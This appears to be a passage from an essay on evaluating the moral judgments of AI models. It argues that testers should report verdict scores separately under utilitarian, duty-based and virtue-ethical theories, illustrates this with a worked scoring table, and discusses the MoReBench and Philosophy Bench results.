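Snoswell, Kilov and Lazar (2026) argue in *Beyond Verdicts* against scoring models with a single moral answer key, because they think reasonable people disagree too much for one to exist. They would rather assess whether a model's reasoning is reasonable and consistent, and whether users can steer it toward different ethical frameworks. The results on option order show that consistency alone is a poor substitute for scoring verdicts. But a tester who accepts that reasonable people disagree can still score verdicts by reporting a separate score under each theory.

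Suppose a test has 60 items on which all three theories agree, 30 that replace a stranger with the captain's daughter, and 10 that replace a stranger with the niece. Three models each follow one theory perfectly. A fourth, erratic model matches 70% of the vote-based labels on each kind of item, with no pattern to its mistakes. The table gives their scores with the credences used so far:

| Model | Labels by vote | Labels by MEC | Utilitarianism | Duty-based ethics | Virtue ethics |
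| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Utilitarian | 70% | 100% | 100% | 70% | 60% |
| Duty-based | 100% | 70% | 70% | 100% | 90% |
| Virtue-ethical | 90% | 60% | 60% | 90% | 100% |
| Erratic | 70% | 58% | 58% | 70% | 66% |

With labels by vote, the utilitarian model gets the same score as the erratic one. A reader who sees only "70%" can't tell whether the model has a coherent moral outlook that the tester considers 40% likely to be correct or makes a lot of mistakes. With labels by MEC, the same utilitarian model scores 100%, which looks like moral perfection. Separate scores for each theory (100%, 70% and 60%) show that the model consistently follows utilitarianism. In this test, the vote produces the same labels as duty-based ethics and MEC produces the same labels as utilitarianism, so each credence-weighted score is the same as a single theory's score.

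Separate scores also make the shared error visible. The utilitarian model is right on 60% to 100% of the items, depending on which theory is correct. Readers who want one number can weight the scores by their own credences, but they couldn't recover the three scores from a weighted total. With the tester's credences, the utilitarian model's expected score is 0.40 × 100 + 0.35 × 70 + 0.25 × 60 = 79.5%, and the duty-based model's is 85.5%. With a credence of 0.60 in utilitarianism and 0.20 in each of the others, the order reverses, with expected scores of 86% and 80%. This calculation doesn't require comparing stakes between theories.

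*MoReBench* already reports results this way. In the part that asks models to reason within a given theory, the average scores were 65.9% for Kantian deontology, 64.8% for utilitarianism and 58.0% for virtue ethics. Scores varied widely between models. On virtue ethics, Gemini 2.5 Pro scored 27.9% and a Qwen3 model scored 74.7%. These scores measure only how well a model knows the theories.

Benedict Brady's Philosophy Bench comes closer to measuring which theory a model follows when it isn't asked to follow one. According to The Decoder's *Same prompt, different morals*, the benchmark gives models 100 realistic dilemmas and classifies their responses as more consequentialist or more deontological. Claude Opus 4.7 carried out only 24% of the requests that would break a deontological principle, while Grok 4.2 was the most consequentialist of the leading models. However, Gemini 3.1 Pro's profile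 shifted considerably when the system prompt favored one approach, so a profile depends on the model's instructions as well as the model. Three language models graded the responses, and two of them were also among the models tested.

Separate scores also have limits. A model that reasonably follows a hybrid theory will get middling scores under every theory unless the tester has listed the hybrid. The scores depend, too, on the mix of items in the test. The 60 uncontested items raise every score in the table, so the tester should report scores on the contested items separately. On those items, the utilitarian model scores 100%, 25% and 0%.

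Scores under a single theory are at least easy to check. To test the *MoReBench* rubrics, six experts wrote deliberately poor, middling and good answers to 30 cases, and five others wrote good answers that reached the opposite conclusions. The rubrics gave significantly different scores to the three levels of quality but nearly equal scores to good answers on opposite sides (0.53 and 0.55). A tester could likewise give the kinship items to committed utilitarians, Kantians and virtue ethicists. If the utilitarians scored well below 100% under utilitarianism, either the labels misstate the theory or the cases leave out facts that its followers consider important. A credence-weighted score can't be checked this way because there is no group of people whose answers it should match.
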